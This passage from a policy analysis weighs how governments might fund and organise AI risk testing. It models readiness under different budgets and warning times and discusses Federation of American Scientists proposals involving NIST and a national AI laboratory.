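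Another kind of reserve pays only for the slow parts of a conversion. Commercial testers could get security clearances before they need them, keep biologists on contract and practise a risk test once a year. If this cut the conversion time from 30 months to 15, $q_C$ would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 for a government with six months of warning. For someone who puts $p$ at 1%, that gain is worth 1, or half of the commercial benefit. This reserve would probably cost much less than a separate risk-testing agency, though nobody has shown that clearances and practice alone could halve the time.

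Governments can also divide the work between institutions, as Holmström and Milgrom's result suggests. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for the classified cyber tests would bring in federally funded research centres as assessors and also have NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. NIST would get a public task whose output anyone can inspect, and the confidential checking would go to people who aren't judged by how many reports they publish.

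The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a new research centre under the Commerce Department. Its paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the department's work on AI. That work includes standards and intellectual property as well as export controls and the reliability of advanced systems, so the laboratory would start with a mixture of missions too. It would take time to build, which makes existing centres the safer choice for anyone who expects only a few months of warning.

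These comparisons assume that a legislature would provide the same amount for either purpose. If it would give less for risk testing, even a pessimist may prefer the commercial route. Suppose a pure risk programme could raise only a quarter as much, and that $q$ again rises with the square root of the money, from 0.1 with no funding to 0.6 with the full budget. The smaller programme would reach only 0.35, less than the 0.4 from a full commercial budget with 18 months of warning. A risk programme would need at least 36% of the full budget to match that. Britain's experience suggests that risk testing doesn't always get the smaller budget, but the British government committed the money in 2023, when AI safety had unusual support from a prime minister.
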